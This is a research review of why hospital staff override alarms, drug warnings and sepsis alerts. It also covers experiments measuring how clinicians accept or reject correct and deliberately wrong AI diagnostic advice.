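Speed is the reason staff give most directly. The neonatal nurses entered high rates because filling the tubing took an hour and their patients' needs were urgent. Koppel and colleagues heard that scanning was slower than other methods, and that nurses rushed or omitted steps when too few were on duty. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review of interview and observation studies, found complaints that the many steps slowed the work, but also reports of time saved compared with paper records. The time saved may depend on whether the equipment works and fits the ward's routine.

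Many other reasons for overrides involve equipment that does not suit the task. A pharmacy might send two 20-milligram tablets when the scanner would accept only one 40-milligram tablet. Nurses in the neonatal unit used basic mode partly because the library included too few of the fluids they gave. Insulin users often know things they cannot enter into the controller. *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use* reports interviews with 24 adults, adolescents and parents before and after three months with a controller. Most wanted to work with it more closely, for instance by entering a change in routine or how hard they were exercising.

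By users' own accounts, distrust matters more with insulin controllers than with the other equipment. Nefs reports that users trust the controller least around meals and exercise, and that people who have managed their own diabetes for many years are more sceptical. People who already had well-controlled blood sugar and high standards found it hardest to give up control. Their skill may make some of their overrides better, but frequent intervention can prevent the controller from learning how to treat them. Some people turn the automatic mode off. Up to a third of users of one first-generation system had stopped using it within three to six months.

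These studies contain little direct testimony that staff override warnings because they have learned to expect false alarms, although researchers often explain high override rates this way. The explanation is plausible, and the pump in the neonatal unit warned about some morphine doses only 20% above the soft limit. But Souza and colleagues had no override reasons to analyse, and Chinsky and colleagues raise desensitisation as their own concern, without having asked therapists about it. The closest evidence is from Koppel and colleagues, who found that scanners beeped for most functions and that nurses could confuse or ignore the beeps for a wrong scan.

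People's explanations for overrides are also limited as evidence. A nurse who must enter a reason before giving a drug may choose whichever is quickest, as the meaningless entries in the Saudi prescribing records suggest. "Will not scan" could mean a broken scanner, a torn label or a single half-hearted attempt. Melton and colleagues talked to nurses about patterns in the data but held no structured interviews. Few people will readily admit to copying a wristband if their hospital forbids it, and insulin users may hold back because they fear a doctor's disapproval.

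Watching people at work avoids some of these problems. An observer can see a nurse scan a code on a door frame, which the log would record as a correct check, but may still have to ask why the nurse did it. Nurses may also follow the rules more carefully when watched. Koppel and colleagues told the nurses that they were studying how staff gave medicines. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* used disguised observation in four Dutch hospitals, meaning that staff did not know exactly what the observer was looking for.

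## Observational studies of alarm fatigue and overridden drug warnings

Bedside monitor alarms don't block any action, so a nurse who ignores one usually leaves no override for the hospital to count. Researchers have counted the alarms and used video to measure how long nurses take to respond. Overriding a warning on a drug order does leave a record, and some researchers have reviewed these overrides one at a time. The monitors in these studies use fixed limits and conventional heart-rhythm programs, and the drug warnings follow written rules, whereas the sepsis alerts that many American hospitals now use come from machine learning.

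### How many monitor alarms are false

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 a day for each occupied bed. A nurse looking after two such patients would hear an alarm about every four minutes.

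The figure of 187 covers only audible alarms, but PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from a US government website on patient safety, presents it as the daily average for all roughly 2.5 million alarms. With silent messages included, the average was about 1,250.

A few patients produced a large share of the alarms. One had ongoing atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, but the monitor's upper limit stayed at the hospital's default of 130. Over six days, the monitor gave more than 30,000 alarms for the irregular rhythm and the high rate, although the staff already knew about both. Drew and colleagues suggest that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and changed the rhythm alarm to a silent message.

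Four nurse scientists examined all 12,671 alarms of six heart-rhythm types to find out how many were false. They had recordings from seven electrocardiogram leads, although the bedside screen displayed only two. When an alarm indicated that the heart had stopped, they checked whether arterial pressure had fallen to near zero at the same time or the patient's notes recorded a cardiac arrest. They judged the alarm false if any lead still showed a heartbeat. Two of them separately rated a sample of 300 alarms and agreed on 95% of them.

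Reviewers in the study judged 88.8% of the alarms they examined to be false. One patient, whose heartbeat produced an unusually small signal in most leads, accounted for 45% of these alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the rest were too. The six alarm types examined made up only about 3% of the audible alarms, so the study does not show how many alarms of other types were false.

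The average also hides large differences between types:

| Alarm | Number | Judged false |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers and pumps no blood) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (the heart has stopped) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast, abnormal rhythm) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (abnormal but usually harmless) | 4,361 | 95% |

A nurse who assumed every alarm was as reliable as the average would badly misjudge ventricular fibrillation alarms, two-thirds of which were real.

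A true alarm may still need no action. Of the 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device corrected the rhythm each time. Only 12 of the other 168 lasted 30 seconds or more, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died. Researchers therefore often count "actionable" alarms, which the international alarm standard defines as those that require staff to intervene within a set time to prevent or reverse deterioration. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, a 2025 paper, fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms meet that definition.

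*Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* (2024) gives a more recent count for adult intensive care. Ordinary surgical and medical units averaged about 123 alarms per bed a day, and two temporary COVID-19 units averaged 142 and 157. The ordinary units' average is lower than San Francisco's 187, but this does not necessarily mean that monitors have improved. Technical alarms, such as those for a loose lead, made up only about 5 of the 123 in the ordinary units, but may have made up as many as 80 of the 187 in San Francisco. If so, the two averages without technical alarms are close, at roughly 118 and 107.

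### Deaths linked to alarms

*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites the FDA for a figure of 566 alarm-related deaths. The agency's database of medical device incidents depends on reports from manufacturers and hospitals, so the total probably misses many cases. "Alarm-related" is also broader than alarm fatigue, since it could cover alarms that never sounded or that somebody had turned off.

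PSNet reports that a 2011 *Boston Globe* investigation identified more than 200 deaths over five years in which staff had failed to respond properly to monitor alarms. Neither this total nor the earlier one includes alarms that staff ignored without harm, so neither shows how often ignoring an alarm leads to harm.

Even in a single case, it can be hard to show that alarm fatigue was the cause. Drew and colleagues describe a death that the press publicised in 2010. The monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators took this as a sign of alarm fatigue, which they concluded had contributed to the death. But staff would also have no memory of the alarms if they had been in another room or could not hear them over other noise.

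### Whether earlier alarms slow the response

*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) tested whether exposure to alarms slows nurses down. The researchers put up to six cameras in patients' rooms at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours, with half of the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. They counted an alarm as actionable if it was correct and led to treatment or a consultation, or should have done. A physician checked the classification of nearly every alarm.

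By that standard, 12.9% of alarms about the patient's condition were actionable in intensive care, compared with 1.0% on the ward. The researchers then timed how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a window or door, when an alarm sounded with no clinician present. The median was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward.

For each of these alarms, the researchers counted how many alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours had needed no action. They grouped the counts into 0 to 29, 30 to 79, and 80 or more. Response times rose from each group to the next in both intensive care and the ward, and the increases were statistically significant. The analysis compared each nurse's responses with that same nurse's other responses, so the result isn't simply due to slower nurses having patients with more of these alarms.

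The study may still not show that the earlier alarms caused the delay. A loose sensor keeps setting off alarms until somebody fixes it, so a slow response can cause a high alarm count as well as result from one. A nurse may also have checked on a child with frequent alarms ten minutes earlier and have good reason to think the child is fine. The sample was too small to adjust for workload or severity of illness. When they could, the researchers also recruited nurses whose patients had the most alarms. The nurses knew they were on camera, and four of the 36 said they had responded faster because of it.

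The same group later filmed 38 nurses for more than 500 hours. PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) reports that the nurses took over ten minutes on average to respond and that fewer than 1% of alarms were actionable. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that they took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes to respond to others. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, they also responded sooner if they had already responded to an alarm that needed intervention. The averages seem to have been 5.5 and 10.7 minutes, although HealthExec describes the groups differently.

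These differences suggest that nurses had not stopped listening altogether but were estimating how likely an alarm was to matter, in line with the decision rule for overrides. Other results fit desensitisation or tiredness better. Response time rose by 15% with each hour of the shift, which would roughly triple it over eight hours. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster than their colleagues, which could mean that years of false alarms had slowed the others or that new nurses are more cautious. Bonafide's group thought that long-term exposure to alarms might affect response times more than exposure over a few hours.

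Waiting is also often a reasonable response to a monitor alarm. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue* (2026) reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit lasted 30 seconds or less. Such short alarms might explain some of the findings in Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019), which reports that nurses in a general hospital did not respond to 67% of alarms and frequently found that no further assessment or treatment was necessary.

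How much frequent alarms slow staff down, if at all, seems to depend on the alarm's priority. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* covers three Swedish departments in October and November 2023, where staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the more urgent of two levels of alarm and 132 seconds to confirm the less urgent. In the busier departments, an alarm of some kind occurred about every 30 seconds. The study's estimates imply that doubling that rate would delay confirmation by about 1 second for the urgent alarms and 25 seconds for the others. Hours with more alarms probably also have more patients, so workload could explain part of the delay. Staff can also confirm an alarm without examining the patient.

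*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, a 2023 study, notes that researchers have not agreed how to measure alarm fatigue or established how strongly the number of alarms affects it. The Philadelphia studies cannot show whether slow responses harmed anyone. In the first study, about 14 of the 1,431 alarms about patients' condition on the ward were actionable, too few to tell whether nurses responded late to actionable alarms.

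### Reviewing overridden drug warnings

A prescribing system records whether the prescriber changed the order after a warning, but reviewers have to judge from the patient's notes whether an override was right.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug interaction warnings in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The software was set up to leave out many unimportant interactions. From 2009 to 2011, it displayed 24,849 warnings, and prescribers accepted 40% of them. Reviewers randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, 496 in all, and judged 68.2% of them appropriate.

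The other 158 overrides exposed patients to serious risks. The risk was a sharp fall in blood pressure in 28.5% of these cases, serotonin syndrome (a potentially fatal reaction to too much of the brain chemical serotonin) in 21.5%, and heart damage in 16.5%. Most patients who take such drug combinations may come to no harm.

If the same proportion applied to all the overrides, prescribers would have made about 4,700 inappropriate overrides in three years, or about 19% of the warnings. But the sample came only from the prescribers who overrode warnings most often. They may have been less careful than their colleagues, or their patients may have needed risky drug combinations more often, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

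The criteria can affect such results as much as the prescribers do. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* describes a study in which reviewers judged whether a warning suited the patient's condition and helped the physician, separately from whether the physician had overridden it. The researchers chose 20 warnings that physicians often overrode and excluded those that were hard to judge, such as warnings to reduce a dose without specifying by how much. Excluding these makes the judgements more reliable, but leaves little evidence about the situations in which a prescriber would most need guidance.

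That study also changed the definition of an override. The researchers had previously counted a warning as accepted if the physician cancelled the order, but they noticed that many of these physicians later prescribed the same drug again. They therefore began to count an identical order for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. A hospital that looks only at the first response would record these warnings as successes.

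Few researchers have measured how often inappropriate overrides injure patients, and PSNet notes a similar lack of research on harm from alert fatigue in general. It describes one serious case, which cannot show how common such harm is. Colleagues had told a doctor to "just ignore the alerts", and a teenager in hospital received 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic the doctor ordered.

### Why a high override rate can be safe

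Physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug-interaction warnings in 2020, as Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) report in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. That rate is much higher than the 60% at the Harvard practices, but in most of the overrides the physicians said they would follow the warning's recommendation. They said they would monitor the patient in 33% of overrides, the most common reason given, and adjust the dose in another 27.1%.

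The system counted an override when physicians kept the drug, even if they said they would follow the advice. Many drug interactions are safe if someone checks a blood test or lowers the dose, and for some patients the alternative drug is worse. If the stated reasons were true, physicians dismissed only about 37% of the warnings for other reasons, and some of those may also have been good.

Reviewers could check whether the reasons were true by looking for the blood test or the new dose in the patient's notes.

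A high override rate may also reflect warnings that are wrong for the patient. For example, allergy warnings can keep appearing after a patient has taken the drug without a reaction. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) cites override rates above 90% for medication warnings.

Hospitals nevertheless keep many warnings that staff nearly always override. Software developers hesitate to remove a warning because they fear liability if a patient is later harmed without it, according to a 2016 commentary cited by PSNet. Keeping the warning may protect the developer from a lawsuit, but it takes up prescribers' time.

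### Sepsis alerts from a learned model

Sepsis can kill within hours or days, and early antibiotics improve the chance of survival. In 2018 Epic, whose medical record software many American hospitals use, released a model that uses data in each patient's record to score their risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Staff receive an alert when the score passes a threshold.

The first version performed poorly. In a 2021 outside evaluation, summarised in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, the model detected only 33% of sepsis cases across 38,455 hospital stays, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It also tended to detect sepsis that doctors already suspected. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but that this fell to 63% when evaluators used only data from before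 clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before a blood culture order. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so an alert could follow from the doctor's own decision to treat, and ignoring such an alert does not harm the patient.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which learns from each hospital's own records. Epic said that by August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Patients developed sepsis in about 3% of these visits. At each site, the researchers set the threshold at the score that would detect 60% of the sepsis cases in their analysis.

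| Health system | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Alerts per case within the next 12 hours | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 13% | 35 | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 26% | 26 | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 25% | 22 | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 20% | 21 | 20% |

The second version was better than the first at every site. At the same detection rate, only 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the first version had developed sepsis. The second version's performance also dropped much less when the researchers counted only alerts that came before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test. Its correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders, depending on the site.

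The last column of the table shows a weakness. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. If those cases count as missed, the detection rate at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%.

The two middle columns differ so much because the first counts each patient once, while the second counts every score above the threshold, and the model recalculates the score every 15 minutes. A patient who stays above the threshold for five hours without developing sepsis counts as one false alarm by the first method and about 20 by the second. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in 31,951 hospital stays. The predictive value was 14.5% per patient but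 4% per prediction. The model's ability to rank patients by risk was also lower per prediction, at 0.62 compared with 0.86 per patient, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance.

The number of alerts that staff would see depends on how the hospital handles repeat alerts. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that silenced further alerts for eight hours after each one. They found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts, but noted that silencing cannot make the remaining alerts more accurate.

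Even a predictive value of 3% to 5% could justify a response. If every alert needed a five-minute check, staff would spend roughly two to three hours for each sepsis case that developed within 12 hours. About one in ten of the patients with sepsis in the study died in hospital, so that time might be well spent if the check led to earlier treatment. It would be wasted if the doctor had already started treatment or if the nurse only had time to glance at the screen.

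### How clinicians respond to sepsis alerts, and whether patients benefit

There is much less evidence on how staff respond to the alerts than on how accurate the alerts are. The 2026 commentary reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, and attributes this to alert fatigue, the burden on staff and the model's failures. An unacknowledged alert is even harder to interpret than an override, because the nurse may have seen it and checked the patient without pressing anything, or may never have seen it.

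Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths or other outcomes. They also acknowledge that their definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated would not count as a case. An alert could also appear correct because it led a doctor to order both. They thought this effect was probably small, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new model replaced the old one.

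The strongest claims of benefit come from other systems. TREWS, a sepsis alert system developed at Johns Hopkins, was in use at five hospitals that treated 6,877 patients with sepsis. When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they did not, a relative reduction of 18.7%. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, rates the study at serious risk of bias because it compares patients by whether their clinicians responded promptly. Clinicians may respond faster on well-staffed shifts, when patients would do better anyway, which would exaggerate the benefit. They may also respond faster to patients who are obviously very ill, which would make the benefit look smaller than it is.

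Other studies compare patients before and after a hospital introduces an alert. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* describes an emergency department where the in-hospital death rate from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after nurses began to receive alerts from a deep-learning model. The share of patients who received the full recommended set of sepsis treatments rose by 5 percentage points. This comparison does not depend on which clinicians responded to the alerts, though other improvements in care during the same period could have contributed to the results.

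A trial that assigns alerts at random avoids both problems. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only 3 of 11 studies measured results beyond prediction accuracy, and only one of the three was randomised. In that trial, at a single centre in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% of those given standard care.

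## Controlled experiments on accepting and rejecting automated advice

Hospital records seldom show whether a clinician was right to dismiss an alert. Researchers can test this in experiments by choosing cases with known answers and controlling the advice each clinician sees. Most of these experiments concern diagnosis. The advice usually comes from a machine-learning model, though some researchers write it themselves and tell participants that a model produced it.

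### How the experiments work

In the standard design, clinicians judge a series of cases with automated advice that is deliberately wrong in some of them. The most direct measure of harm is how many correct judgements become incorrect after the clinician sees the advice. To count these, researchers need to record what each clinician thought without it. Some ask for an answer, show the advice and then let the clinician revise. Others have clinicians judge the same cases with and without the advice, several weeks apart so that they forget their first answers. Giving good advice to one group and flawed advice to another is simpler, but comparing the groups' averages does not show which judgements changed.

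Clinicians make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Researchers can measure omissions only if they include real problems that the system does not flag. They also need cases where the clinician is wrong and the system is right, because rejecting correct advice can harm a patient as much as accepting wrong advice.

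### Radiologists and hospital clinicians given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). The radiologists rated how suspicious each image looked on a standard scale, with a suggested rating from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

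| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The two columns cover different mammograms, so they do not show how many correct judgements the advice overturned. Diagnostic Imaging also notes that the researchers did not compare the results with radiologists reading without AI. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest, the radiologists would have done worse on them even without the advice. Still, the differences of 37 to 60 percentage points are so large that difficulty is unlikely to explain all of them.

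In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 clinicians from 13 American states to read nine short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard model, with explanations, raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

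On these figures, the harm from one biased prediction outweighs the benefit from two standard ones. If clinicians received a mixture of the two, their accuracy would return to baseline when about 28% of the predictions were biased. Below that share, the advice would help on average but still leave some patients worse off.

### Missing what the system did not flag

The evidence on errors of omission is thinner. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. With the AI, they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions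 influence reader performance on mammography*.

The researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, so the result does not mean that screening with AI finds fewer cancers overall. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, which Sánchez also reviews, screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard method, in which two people read each mammogram. The number of cancers that emerged between screening rounds did not rise. Readers may well have paid less attention to the cancers that the AI missed, but the AI evidently helped them find more cancers than they missed as a result.

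### Physicians advised by language models

Bad AI advice can still mislead physicians who have been trained to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the model's unaltered recommendations, and the other half received a version with deliberate errors in three cases.

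Three physicians graded the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. That difference is an average over all six cases, so if the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, it was about 28 points in each of those. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the flawed advice.

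Every physician in the trial had AI advice available, so the comparison does not show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Sánchez adds that all of them had taken the course, which means the trial cannot show whether the course reduced the problem.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each on skin disease. After answering each question, the physicians saw a language-model system's answer and its sources, rated whether the sources supported that answer, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% before the advice to 82.6% after it. Of the 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

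In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. The physicians abandoned the right answer in 17 of these, or 35%. That leaves six other harmful changes, which must have come after the system gave the same correct answer as the physician, so they look more like second thoughts than deference to the system.

### Overturned judgements in pathology

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They made each estimate alone and then, two weeks later, with a prediction from an AI model. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but in 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, or about 7%, an expert whose unaided estimate had been right gave a wrong one after seeing an inaccurate prediction. Some of these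 changes may not be due to the AI, because people who estimate the same image twice often give slightly different answers.

An estimate on a continuous scale can also show how far the advice moved someone. Researchers call this the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If an expert first estimates 40% tumour cells, the AI predicts 60% and the expert settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's prediction influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own first estimate. If the two had equal influence, an AI error of 20 points would move an expert whose first estimate was correct about 10 points away from the right answer.

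Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found far fewer harmful changes in a much larger experiment, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*. Eight pathologists judged 658 lung cases with and without an AI model, in two rounds four weeks apart. The model raised their accuracy from 83.2% to 91.7% and cut the median time per diagnosis by 18%. It was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted judgements. Accuracy fell in 32 of these, and the researchers classed 12, or 0.2% of all assisted judgements, as strict harm.

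### When clinicians reject correct advice

Physicians in the dermatology experiment also rejected correct advice. In 171 decisions the physician was wrong at first and the system was right, and in 61 of these (36%) the physician did not switch to the right answer. Physicians gave up right answers for wrong advice at almost the same rate. But they missed 61 correct answers by rejecting good advice and lost 17 by accepting bad advice, because the system was right far more often than it was wrong.

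The physicians were right in 82.6% of the 736 decisions when they chose for themselves. If they had accepted every answer the system gave, they would have been right in 644, or 87.5%. Their judgement had some value, since they rejected wrong advice about two-thirds of the time, but they also rejected so much correct advice that they lost more accuracy than they gained.

The lung pathology results are similar. Pathologists using the AI were wrong in 8.3% of judgements, or about 437, while the AI was wrong in only 120. If the AI was right in all the others, the pathologists made more than 300 errors even though it had given them the correct answer. That is over 25 times the number of cases classed as strict harm.

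*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier trial that gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. Sánchez reports that the 50 physicians had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked it poor questions, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not measure which. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a later trial in which AI advice improved diagnosis, whether it came before or after the physician's own opinion, but physicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

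People underuse advice from other sources too. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved their judgements on average about 30% of the way towards outside advice, when moving about halfway would usually have been sensible. But general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI moved slightly more than halfway.

These results do not justify accepting automated advice without question, because researchers chose the test cases and a model may do much worse on a hospital's own patients, as the first version of Epic's sepsis model did. A clinician who always agreed with the model would catch none of its errors. But the results are evidence against training that only teaches clinicians to be more sceptical. In the dermatology experiment, a physician who became equally more sceptical of right and wrong advice would have lost more correct answers than they saved.

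Clinicians can also often make both errors, accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice, in the same session. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tested 59 nurses and 9 physicians from a paid online panel. Each read 21 invented cases and accepted or rejected one recommendation per case. They accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%). The true rejection rate may be lower, because the researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections.

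After each case, the participants learned whether the recommendation had been right, and they gained or lost points accordingly. They reported less trust in the wrong recommendations than in the correct ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. How much staff say they trust a system may therefore be a poor guide to whether they will overrule it.

### Why the rates differ so much

Researchers report rates of harm from 0.2% to 50%, partly because they divide by different totals. Guo and colleagues' 0.2% is a share of all judgements, including the great majority in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The 50% in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment is a share of wrong recommendations only. Calculating both shares for three of the experiments makes them easier to compare:

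| Experiment | Advice that was wrong | Harm as a share of all judgements | Harm as a share of judgements with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 2.3% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 12.5% | 2.3% | 18% |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 52% | 26% | 50% |

In the first row, harm means strict harm; in the second, giving up a right answer; and in the third, accepting a wrong recommendation. The third definition is the broadest because it includes participants who would have made the wrong decision anyway.

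The share of all judgements in the bottom row is about 115 times that in the top row. Wrong advice was about 23 times as common in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, and their participants were about five times as likely to follow it. Most of the difference therefore comes from how often the advice was wrong. The researchers chose that rate in one experiment, and the model's accuracy determined it in the other. To estimate its own risk, a hospital needs to know how often its system is wrong and how staff respond when it is.

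Some of the remaining difference may come from whether clinicians answered before seeing the advice. The dermatologists answered first, and the pathologists in the two-round experiments had already judged many of the images alone. Choudhury and colleagues' participants saw the case and the recommendation together and never gave their own diagnosis. People who have already formed an opinion can notice when the advice disagrees and look again, though they may also cling to a wrong first answer. These experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of answering first.

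How easily advice can be checked probably matters as well. When an AI marks a spot on a mammogram, a radiologist can recheck it in seconds, but checking a language model's diagnosis, given with fluent reasons, can take nearly as much work as reaching one independently. Sánchez offers this as an untested hypothesis for why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, provides some support, reporting that people defer more to automated advice as it becomes harder to verify.

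How a system displays its advice can also change the result. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers calculated from the outputs of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The effect also depends on the other models not making the same mistakes as ChatGPT-5.1.

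### Experience, explanations and time pressure

Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. When the suggestion in the mammography experiment was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they were still wrong more than half the time. The difference between the groups was clearest when the system overstated how suspicious an image was.

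Rosbach and colleagues likewise found that pathologists with more experience, and those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. However, those who were more confident during the assisted round relied on it more. An expert who feels sure after seeing the AI's answer may be reassured that the two agree, even if they agree only because the expert moved towards the AI.

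Explanations of a model's predictions have helped less than their designers hoped. Jabbour and colleagues showed half their participants explanatory images, but the images did not prevent the harm from the biased model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and an explanation. The increase from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

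Citations had a stronger association with physicians' decisions, both when the dermatology system was right and when it was wrong. When the system was right and the physician wrong, physicians switched to the right answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported the system's answer, and 34% of the time if they did not. When the system was wrong and the physician right, physicians abandoned their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported the system, and in 2 of 25 if they did not.

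Paying attention to the sources was reasonable, because on questions that three physicians had rated, the system was right 93% of the time when most of them judged a source supportive and 66% of the time otherwise. The danger was greatest in the uncommon cases where a source appeared to support a wrong answer. The researchers did not assign support at random, and a physician who already found the answer convincing may have read the source more generously. The researchers also had the physicians rate every source, which probably made them read more carefully than they would in a clinic.

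Wrong advice may mislead people about as much when it comes from a person as when it comes from an AI system. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels.

In the tumour-cell experiment, when experts replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one, time pressure made their errors larger because they moved further towards the AI's prediction. It did not make these replacements more likely, so counting only overturned judgements would have missed the effect. For a drug dose, the size of the error can matter more than the number of errors, since a patient may tolerate a dose that is 10% too high but not a double dose.

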